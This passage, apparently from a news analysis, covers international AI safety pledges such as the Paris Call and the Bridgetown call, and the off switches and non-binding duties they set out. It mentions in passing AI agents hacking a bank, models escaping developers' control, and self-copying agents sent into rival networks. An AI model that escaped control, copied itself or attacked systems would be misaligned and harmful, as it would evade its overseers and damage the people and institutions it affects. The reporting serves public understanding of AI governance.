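The promise to interrupt models also can't cover copies that people have already downloaded. Two of the signatories are Mistral AI, which publishes some of its models for download, and Hugging Face, which distributes other people's. They can take a model off their websites but can't stop those copies. Mottley wants governments to have an off switch as well. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, she agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank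 in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She would make the switch a condition of sale, which could work for a model that runs on the seller's computers.

None of the texts is binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call gave no timetable or sanctions. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it at its launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. The Bridgetown call is even weaker. It asks governments to develop a framework within a year, which Gill says would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment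 from Washington or Beijing. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that Guterres told the summit he wanted comparable assessments and shared lessons from incidents, without a single model for every country.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call, and that accepting its principles should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX. The Beijing scientists had proposed a similar penalty for countries with weak rules. Exclusion from the market is a threat that a developer can understand and avoid, but Macron's version first needs more precise duties, because a company can endorse the principle of early warning and still wait four weeks to report an escape.

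None of the three texts includes a specific commitment not to order or permit replication, even though this duty is the easiest for a government to keep and the one that threats can best enforce. This is probably because the drafters were thinking about companies. The Bridgetown organizers also left military uses of AI off the agenda. A government that sent a self-copying agent into a rival's networks would apparently break none of the specific commitments in these texts, only the September appeal's general demand that states use AI in line with international law.
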